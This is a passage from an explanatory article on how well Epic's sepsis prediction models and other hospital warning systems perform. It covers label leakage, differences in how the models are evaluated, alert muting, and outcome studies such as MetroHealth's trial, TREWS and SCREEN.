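The two sides also disagreed about who had sepsis. Epic trained the model on patients with a billing code for sepsis. Hospitals assign these codes to get paid, and Singh points out that coding habits differ between departments and hospitals. The Michigan team instead used criteria closer to those of two federal health agencies, which are based on evidence of infection and organ failure in patients' records.

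The definition also sets when sepsis begins. Singh says Epic placed the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model was therefore trained to predict when clinicians would notice sepsis, and Singh points out that they sometimes miss it. If nobody recognized a patient's sepsis, the patient might never receive a billing code for it, and the model would then have been trained to classify that patient as not having sepsis.

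An earlier test identified sepsis by billing codes, as Epic had. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) covered 8,206 stays at the five Colorado hospitals, and one of the researchers worked for Epic. The model had an AUROC of 0.73 and, at a threshold of 5, a sensitivity of 66% and a PPV of 44%. These results are much better than Michigan's, but more than half of the gap in PPV comes from how common sepsis was. In Colorado, 18% of patients had a sepsis code. At Michigan's sepsis rate of 6.6%, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 20%.

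Singh didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating. No test can settle who has sepsis, so a company can choose a defensible definition and honestly report figures that another hospital can't reproduce. But the Colorado study also found a problem unrelated to billing codes, which was that the score typically reached the threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate measurement, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

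### How a model can "predict" what a doctor already suspects

Suppose a doctor examines a man with pneumonia at 2:00 pm, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The software uses medication orders as an input, so when it recalculates the man's score at 2:15, the score jumps from 4 to 7 and an alert appears. At 4:00 his kidneys begin to fail and he meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who compares the alert with the onset will record a correct prediction with a lead time of 1 hour 45 minutes, even though the doctor ordered antibiotics 15 minutes before the alert.

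Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. The 2021 Michigan study left out scores from after the onset of sepsis, but that doesn't help when doctors act before the onset. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

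The team took each patient's highest score up to three different cut-off times and graded the model at the hospital's threshold of 6:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first of those orders, if earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks better than Epic had advertised when all the scores are included, but it did no better than guessing when the only scores counted are those from which a doctor could still have learned something new. Sepsis occurred in about 5% of all the stays, and a patient who triggered an alert at that stage was no more likely to have it than any other patient.

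Part of the drop occurred because the software has less information about a patient early in a stay, not because of leakage. A typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders when the first sign of treatment appeared and 79 when the patient met the definition of sepsis. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments and patient history but no clinicians' orders. When they counted only scores from before treatment, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this comparison, more than half of the drop in Epic's model would have happened without orders among its inputs, and the rest is consistent with leakage.

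The strictest test may also be somewhat unfair. Doctors sometimes order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis. When the researchers counted only antibiotics and fluids as signs of treatment, the AUROC was 0.55, although a model at that level would still give doctors very little help. Using each patient's highest score may have created another bias, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of scores. Half of the sepsis patients met the definition within five hours of arrival, so they had few scores before treatment, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days. That could help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

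Other hospitals found the same problem with timing. Schertz and colleagues set time zero at 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, because such an order inflates the score. At a threshold of 8, the model had flagged only 20% of confirmed sepsis cases by then. It flagged another 65% later and never flagged the rest. SIRS had flagged 43% by the same point, but with many more false alarms.

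*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The model raised alerts in 7,183 visits, 31% of which involved sepsis at some point, and it missed 3,180 of the 5,433 sepsis cases. Half of the alerts for sepsis patients came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero. The study gives two different counts of patients flagged in the six hours before onset, 550 and 1,126, so its exact figures for early warning are doubtful. Staff could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the treatment researchers used to identify sepsis.

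At another emergency department, a researcher named Burgin found that the alerts didn't lead doctors to order antibiotics sooner. In many cases the alert came after doctors had already ordered them, MDedge reported from the conference where Burgin presented the results.

Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher on the 2024 Michigan study, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* also reports Epic's response, which cited published studies of the same model in working hospitals. In those studies, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower and patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. By then, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic had already adopted a more common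 definition of sepsis onset and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. These changes accompanied the second version.

The choice of which scores to count also helps explain why published results differ so much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUROCs for the first model ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. Kamran and colleagues produced an even wider range from one hospital's patients by changing only the cut-off time.

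### Different hospitals and a pandemic

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues published a comparison of nine hospitals in one network, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. Patel and colleagues obtained the AUROC for each hospital, and these ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of encounters, and 0.72 in both of the hospitals where it was rarest, at 4 to 5%.

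Prevalence alone doesn't change AUROC, so something else about the patients must have differed. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to detect in patients who are already very sick. With only nine hospitals, they couldn't tell which of these factors mattered most. The pattern is still awkward for buyers, because the model worked worst in the hospitals with the most sepsis.

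A hospital's patients can also change within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day:

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
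| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of alerts rose by 43%, and two weeks later it had reached 1,504 a day. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer and sicker patients. If the only change had been that healthier patients stayed away, the share of patients with an alert would have risen, but not the number of alerts.

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra alerts were accurate. Many of the patients were gravely ill, so a general warning about their condition might have been right. But hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics don't treat a virus. Even correct alerts can overwhelm staff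 when many patients deteriorate at once, much as requests from Waymo's taxis surged during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

Pausing the model kept Michigan's nurses from being overwhelmed by alerts, but it also removed whatever warning the model gave. Wong and colleagues argue that hospitals need people who can assess and disable such alerts quickly. A hospital that counts its alerts every day could notice a surge before its nurses have to report it.

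### The randomized study at MetroHealth

The best evidence in the model's favor comes from MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Tarabichi and colleagues began with a nine-month silent trial in its emergency department. At a threshold of 5, the software would have raised fewer than 12 alerts a day. Its sensitivity was 89.5% and its positive predictive value was 27%, far above Michigan's 33% and 12%.

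The two hospitals had measured different things. MetroHealth looked only at patients with a suspected infection and checked whether the model flagged those who later died or spent at least three days in intensive care. It counted an infection as suspected only if the patient had both a culture and antibiotics, so every patient in the test had received antibiotics, and ordering them could raise the score. The alert came before the antibiotics in only 53.6% of cases. In Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*, Singh suggests that MetroHealth counted many patients whose sepsis doctors had already recognized. Tarabichi attributes the better results partly to using the model only in the emergency department, and argues that it matters more whether the model helps doctors do better than they would alone.

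MetroHealth then ran a test to answer that question. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports on 598 patients seen between August and December 2019, who were split into two groups by the last digit of their internal identification number. For 285 patients, an alert put a flag on the department's electronic patient board and sent a message to a pharmacist. For the other 313, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone.

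As well as acknowledging the message, the pharmacist read the patient's chart and talked to the treating clinician, according to PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist sped up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids. MetroHealth had also standardized its sepsis care and trained its staff before the study began, so both groups benefited from that work.

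| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Died in hospital | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Died within 28 days | 6.0% | 9.9% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the differences in deaths were not. Roughly 70% of patients in each group received antibiotics, so the alerts seem to have sped up treatment without causing more of it. Doctors ordered antibiotics sooner after the alert, at a median of 0.6 hours instead of 1.4, and patients then received them sooner after the order. Patients whom the software had flagged first also received antibiotics sooner, after 2.7 hours with the alert and 3.6 without it, which is hard to explain if the model was only repeating what doctors had already decided.

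Random assignment makes this trial much stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparisons behind most claims for sepsis alerts. Tarabichi warns that such comparisons can make a new tool look more effective than it is, because the death rate from sepsis tends to fall over time as hospitals improve their care and diagnose milder cases. But the trial took place in one emergency department, and the staff knew which patients had a flag. Barey told Siwicki that the hospital ended the trial early because the new process was working so well. Trials stopped early for this reason tend to overestimate benefits.

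The gain of 1.6 days also looks large for antibiotics that arrived about 40 minutes sooner, since the evidence that such short delays matter is weak. In the study, patients who received antibiotics sooner tended to spend more days out of hospital, but the correlation was only 0.18. Some of the gain may be due to chance, or to other things the pharmacists and clinicians did once they began discussing the patient.

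MetroHealth's and Michigan's results are compatible. Singh accepts that a model with modest accuracy can shorten the wait for antibiotics when a hospital pairs it with a good response, and he credits MetroHealth with sending a single alert to someone who could act on it. Tarabichi likewise credits the staff rather than the software with saving lives. The MetroHealth study compared an alert plus a pharmacist with neither, so it can't show how much the model contributed. A simpler score might have done as well if its alerts had gone to the same pharmacist.

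## The second Epic Sepsis Model: better ranking, many false alerts

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It ranks patients better than the first version, and Epic's accuracy figures have held up in outside tests. But when researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, about three quarters or more of the patients it flagged didn't develop sepsis. Its measured accuracy is also much lower when researchers grade each score separately instead of each hospital stay as a whole.

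### What Epic changed

The first version multiplied each input by a fixed weight. The second uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a chain of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the pulse is above 110 and then whether the temperature is above 38°C. A fast pulse can therefore count for more in a patient who also has a fever, which a fixed weight doesn't allow. Training starts with one small tree and repeatedly adds another to reduce the remaining errors, and the score combines the results of all the trees. The model uses 66 inputs, which Epic chose from 900 candidates. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

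Epic also stopped using billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis. It told Becker's Hospital Review, for the article *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had switched to the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3. This requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points on the SOFA scale of organ failure. Hospital records don't directly show whether a doctor suspects an infection, so researchers look for antibiotics given around the time of a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. The new definition avoids the quirks of billing but still depends on what clinicians notice. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

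Hospitals can now also train the model on their own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system based in Boston, did this. Epic set the model's structure and inputs, staff matched each input to the local records, and the model learned from about 250,000 patient visits in early 2023. Hospitals can instead run a "global" version without local training. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second model, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

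### Four health systems, four thresholds

Wong and colleagues tested the new model on 227,091 hospital visits at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Karandeep Singh and Yasir Tarabichi, who had reached such different conclusions about the first version, worked on this study together. All four systems had tuned the model. To make the results comparable, the team set each system's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases, grading once per stay:

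| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

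The first version ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, and it did worse than the second version at every site. The comparison may slightly favor the second version, because staff could see its alerts and may have responded by ordering cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. But the share of patients with sepsis didn't change noticeably after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

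The new model also seems much less dependent on doctors' suspicions. When the team compared its scores with the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, instead of with the onset of sepsis, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. In a similar test at Michigan, the first version's AUROC had dropped to 0.47.

The model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it during a long stay. The mix of patients probably matters too. Half of the visits at these two sites lasted about five hours or less, and many of these patients were presumably never very ill. The model can easily rank them below a patient with sepsis, and each correctly ranked pair raises the AUROC.

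Mass General Brigham's results show how large this effect can be. About two thirds of the visits there ended in the emergency department without an admission. The AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a ward nurse, because she chooses only among her own patients, who have all been admitted.

The thresholds differed even more than the AUROCs. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's 14, it would have raised more alerts than it needed to reach 60%. Tuning adds to the problem because it gives each hospital a slightly different model, so the same score may mean different things at different hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all visits and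 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Epic suggests starting at 25 and adjusting after local tests.

### The first hour

Epic found in its own tests that the model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour at the hospital unless complete blood count results are available, and it recommends ignoring those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15% in Oregon, 20% at MetroHealth and 30% at Michigan.

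The 60% sensitivity in the table applies only to the cases that remained after the exclusions. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 54% of Emory's. This count is harsh because some of the excluded patients must have been obviously ill when they arrived, and the staff would have learned nothing from an alert. But a hospital that relies on the model to screen new arrivals needs another method for the first hour, or faster blood tests. Software that ranks robots could have a similar gap just after a robot comes online.

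### How far ahead does an alert have to be right?

A patient's score may stay above the threshold for a whole day before she develops sepsis. If the model scores her every 15 minutes, that is 96 high scores. If a high score counts as a true alert only when sepsis begins within 4 hours, the last 16 are true and the other 80 are false. With a 12-hour limit, 48 are true. If sepsis at any later point in the stay counts, all 96 are true.

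Wong and colleagues graded every score in this way, using the same thresholds as before. The number needed to evaluate changed several-fold:

| Sepsis begins within | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| The rest of the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Which row to use depends on what staff do with an alert. If a nurse goes to the bedside expecting to find a patient who needs treatment now, the 4-hour figures are closest to what she will experience. If staff put the patient on a watchlist, the figures for the whole stay are more relevant. For the same software and patients at Michigan, Oregon and MetroHealth, the tool looks about nine to fifteen times less demanding if a vendor reports only the last row instead of the first.

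The model usually crossed the threshold hours before sepsis began, which should leave time to act. The median lead time was 1.9 hours at Emory, 4.2 at MetroHealth and 7.3 at Michigan. The paper lists 10.3 hours for Oregon, but it lists the same number and range for the time from arrival to sepsis, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Mass General Brigham ran its tuned model silently on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. Dutta and colleagues then evaluated the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3, which they had used to train the model, is common in clinical research. Official reports on the quality of American hospitals are based on SEP-1, and public health agencies use the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is.

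| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV | 11% | 7% | 6% |

The AUROC was highest for SEP-1, although the model was trained on a different definition. One likely reason is that SEP-1 places the onset of sepsis latest, so the patient's score has more time to rise before the grading stops. The Adult Sepsis Event places onset earliest, and the three AUROCs follow the same order as the three onset times, although three results can't prove the explanation. The PPV was highest for Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts the most patients as cases. Depending on the definition, a vendor could truthfully advertise this model with an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94.

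The PPVs in the table are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity. For Sepsis-3, this threshold was a score of 9, which caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all visits. Across the nine hospitals, that works out to about 250 flagged patients a day, of whom fewer than 30 had or would develop sepsis. Raising the threshold helped, but the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at scores that very few patients reached.

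Dutta and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict sepsis before clinicians recognized it. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC didn't fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. They nevertheless conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognized sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

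Label leakage might explain the fall in AUROC, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38, which would be odd if the model had only lost information. Limiting the analysis to patients who had a lactate test could explain both changes, because sepsis is more common among them and those without sepsis are sicker and harder to distinguish from those with it. In the four-system study, a comparison with the first lactate order lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.02. The new model probably does give some warning before doctors act, but its AUROC of 0.75 may be a fair estimate of how well it ranks patients doctors are already worried about.

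### Why grading once per stay can flatter a tool

Researchers at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system in the Boston area, ran the untuned version silently in 2024. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports the results for 31,951 stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis, at Epic's suggested threshold of 25. The team graded the same model in three ways:

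| | Per stay | Per score | Per score, with muting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 | 24 |

For the per-stay result, the team took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score from the whole stay if the patient never developed sepsis. For the per-score result, they started two hours after admission. At each hour from then on, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

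An invented example with three patients shows why the per-stay method gives better results:

1. A woman's score is above 25 for two hours on her first day, then drops. Two days later it is above 25 again for the last three hours before she develops sepsis. Per-stay grading discards the first episode because it was more than 8 hours before the onset, and records one true alert.
2. A man's score is above 25 for six hours, but he never develops sepsis. Per-stay grading records one false alert, however long the score stays high.
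3. Another patient goes home after four hours with a low score. Per-stay grading records a correct negative, although the model had little time to go wrong.

The tool has a sensitivity of 100% and a PPV of 50% when researchers grade each stay as a whole. Suppose they grade each 15-minute score separately instead. The woman has 12 true high scores and 8 false ones, and the man has 24 false ones, so 12 of the 44 high scores are true, a PPV of 27%. Only 12 of the 32 scores in the 8 hours before the woman's sepsis are high, so the sensitivity is 38%.

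The third patient resembles many at Tufts. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, while the median stay with sepsis was almost a week. A model has few chances to raise a false alert during a short stay.

But per-stay grading doesn't always favor the tool. Lichtner (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, tested a different sepsis model on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have longer records than sepsis patients had before onset, so the model scored them more times. The extra scores raised the highest scores of patients without sepsis towards those of the sepsis patients, which made the per-stay AUROC too low.

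Lichtner corrected for this by pairing each patient without sepsis with a sepsis patient and cutting off both records the same length of time after admission. This raised the per-stay AUROC by 0.08 and hardly changed the per-score result. A buyer therefore needs to know how many hours of scores a per-stay figure includes for each group.

Per-score grading has weaknesses too. Its results depend on how far ahead researchers look, as the four-system study showed. It also counts forty high scores in a row as forty alerts, though a nurse might see them as one. The Tufts team recommends reporting results from both grading methods.

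### How an early alert can hide a later one

To avoid sending alerts about the same patient every 15 minutes, most hospitals use muting, which suppresses further alerts for a fixed time after the first. Wong and colleagues found that 8 hours of muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share of true alerts remained low.

In the Berlin study, at a threshold that caught 80% of the hours before sepsis, each patient without sepsis triggered 0.55 alarms an hour. At that rate, a ten-bed unit with no sepsis would get about 130 alarms a day. With 4 hours of muting it would get about 34, but muting also cut alarms about patients who did have sepsis by about three quarters.

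Muting can also block a useful alert. Suppose a man's score reaches 27 at 2:00 pm. A nurse checks him and finds nothing wrong, and the software mutes his alerts until 10:00 pm. At 8:00 pm his score climbs to 60, but nobody receives an alert, and at midnight he develops sepsis. The 2:00 pm alert came ten hours before onset, so it counts as false under an 8-hour limit. The software could alert the staff again after 10:00 pm, but by then four of the last six hours before onset would have passed.

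Such cases may be common, because alerts cluster at the start of a stay. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 2 to 3% of later scores. The study's supplement reports that, with muting switched on, the model flagged 3,601 patients two hours after admission. Of these, 200 developed sepsis in the next 8 hours, and the model missed another 142 patients who did. At 12 hours it flagged 83 patients, 4 of them correctly, and missed 37.

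With muting, sensitivity averaged over the stay was only 7%. This figure probably exaggerates the harm from muting. If the alert at 2:00 pm is correct and sepsis begins at 8:00 pm, the method seems to count the muted hours in between as misses, even though staff have already been warned. A fairer test would count a miss only when staff received no useful alert before sepsis began.

### Is the per-score AUROC really 0.62?

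The other two studies also graded the model per score and got much better results. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within 8 hours, and the four health systems had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within 4 hours. One obvious difference is that Tufts used the untuned model, and the Tufts researchers expect tuning to improve it. But the untuned model's per-stay AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned models. If the lack of tuning had badly damaged the ranking, the per-stay AUROC should have been low too.

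The method of calculation is a more likely cause. An AUROC normally uses the full range of scores, so that a patient at 80 ranks above a patient at 40 even if both are over the threshold. If a researcher instead enters only "alert" or "no alert", many pairs are tied, and a tie counts as half. With sensitivity *s* and specificity *p*, the result is then simply their average:

AUROC = s × p + ½ × [s × (1 − p) + (1 − s) × p] = (s + p) / 2

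The first term covers pairs in which only the true case has an alert, and the second covers the ties. For the muted model, the Tufts supplement reports an average sensitivity of 0.07 and an average specificity of 0.99. The mean of these two values is 0.53, the same as the AUROC the researchers reported. That AUROC therefore seems to describe the alerts at one threshold and not the model's full ranking, so it doesn't show that the model ranks patients at random.

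The same calculation may explain the 0.62. It can be applied to the results from the four health systems, using their 4-hour sensitivity and specificity:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC from the full range of scores | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

By this measure, Tufts's untuned model would be about level with Michigan's tuned one. The other Tufts figures are also consistent with this. After the first two hours, the model flagged about 2.5% of scores, and sepsis followed within 8 hours of about 0.4% of all scores. At those rates, a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 97.5% would give the published PPV of 4%, and the two would average to the published 0.62.

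Tufts also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results. This compares patients only with others who have been in the hospital equally long. The other studies pooled all the scores, which makes ranking easier because both high scores and sepsis are concentrated in the first hours. Together, the differences between the studies could account for most or all of the gap, but working out exactly how much each contributes would require the patient data.

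The dispute over AUROC matters less to staff because, in each study, someone who responded to every high score would usually find a patient who was not about to develop sepsis. At Tufts, 4% of high scores were followed by sepsis within 8 hours. In the four health systems, the share was 1% to 4% within 4 hours and 3% to 5% within 12 hours.

### Staff time and patient outcomes

None of these three studies tested whether the second version helps patients. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) examined outcomes in a health system that began showing clinicians scores from Epic's sepsis model in August 2024. It is unclear which version the health system used. Over the next four months, 1.21% of inpatients died. A statistical model trained on earlier patients had predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted.

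A one-third drop in deaths is too large to credit to the alerts without better evidence. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for about 46% of deaths in hospital. If the share was similar here, deaths among these patients would have had to fall by about 70% to produce that drop. The patients before and after the change may have differed. The study included about 6,000 hospital stays a month before the change and 3,400 a month after it, and sepsis became less common. The comparison was also between one autumn and more than a year of earlier data.

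A hospital that adopts the model still has to work out how many alerts its staff can handle. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) examines this problem using Epic sepsis scores from NewYork-Presbyterian, which was considering them as a replacement for alerts based on the SIRS checklist. Hospitals often choose an alert threshold based only on predictive accuracy. The paper shows mathematically that this isn't the best choice when staff time is limited. A threshold that suits a hospital with a dedicated sepsis team could produce more alerts than nurses can answer at a hospital without one.

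## Warning systems tested on patient outcomes: TREWS, SCREEN and CONCERN

A hospital can choose an alert threshold its staff can handle and still not know whether the alerts help patients. Researchers have to compare patients whose staff saw the alerts with similar patients whose staff didn't, and few have done so. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covered 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, only three of which measured care or patient outcomes once the alerts were in use.

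Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* against treating accuracy as a substitute for evidence on patient outcomes. Alerts can do harm if they lead staff to treat patients who were never in danger.

Unusually large studies of TREWS, SCREEN and CONCERN all reported fewer deaths, but the three studies differ greatly in how well they rule out other explanations.

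### TREWS: fewer deaths after prompt confirmation

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, is a machine-learning model developed at Johns Hopkins University. It analyzes patients' electronic records in real time and alerts clinicians when it finds signs of possible sepsis. A clinician confirms or dismisses the alert. The software also helps manage treatment.

Adams and colleagues published the main outcome study in 2022. It covered more than 590,000 patient encounters, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The study compared deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.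 The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies death rates of roughly 14% and 18%.

The main objection is that clinicians, not chance, decided which patients were in which group. Suppose the alert has no effect at all. Of 2,000 patients with sepsis, half have textbook symptoms and a 12% risk of death. The other half have symptoms that are easy to confuse with their other illnesses, and 20% of them die. Clinicians confirm 75% of the textbook cases within three hours but only 35% of the confusing ones:

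| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook symptoms | 750 patients, 90 deaths | 250 patients, 30 deaths |
| Confusing symptoms | 350 patients, 70 deaths | 650 patients, 130 deaths |
| Total | 1,100 patients, 160 deaths (14.5%) | 900 patients, 160 deaths (17.8%) |

In this example, prompt confirmation appears to save about three lives per hundred patients but actually saves none. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, which would remove this false effect if the records showed how confusing each case was, but they probably show this only in part. Staffing could also make prompt confirmation look more beneficial than it is, since a ward with enough nurses and doctors to answer alerts quickly is likely to do other things quickly too. But if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, the comparison would understate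 the benefit.

All the patients compared were in hospitals that used TREWS, so the study also can't show what happens when a hospital adopts it. Later accounts often leave out these limits. The October 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, but nobody randomized the responses.

The figures for treatment times have the same weakness. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* cites a companion study in which Henry and colleagues linked TREWS to patients getting antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner. But clinicians who confirm an alert believe the patient has sepsis, so they will order antibiotics sooner than those who aren't yet convinced. In the randomized trial at MetroHealth, patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

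*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews about TREWS with 20 clinicians at a 285-bed community hospital. The hospital had previously used a pop-up alert based on the SIRS checklist and signs of organ failure. When the interviews began, TREWS had been running in the emergency department for 11 months and on the wards for six. The researchers concluded that adoption depends on how well clinicians and the software work together. Interviews can explain why staff use a tool but don't measure how many alerts they answer.

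A more recent study has the same problem as the TREWS comparison. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 2,906 ward patients after software raised an alert about them. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and about 15 of these (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with about 31 of the rest (2.07%). A patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert, before anyone had come, would presumably have counted in the second group, which would make a prompt response look protective even if it isn't. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a randomized trial of a similar tool at several hospitals.

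### SCREEN: a simple rule, switched on ward by ward

Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran SCREEN, a trial of a sepsis alert, in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The alert used qSOFA, the short bedside score that flagged only 23% of sepsis cases in the German ambulance records. A patient scores one point each for fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure and altered mental state, and 2 points within 12 hours triggered the alert.

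The software alerted the patient's nurse and physician. NEJM Journal Watch reports that they were expected to acknowledge the alert, document their assessment and consider what to do. Recommended steps included a lactate test, cultures, fluids and antibiotics. The hospitals had trained staff beforehand.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the alert but chance decides when. A version with three groups of wards would look like this:

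| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Hidden | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Group B | Hidden | Hidden | Shown | Shown |
| Group C | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |

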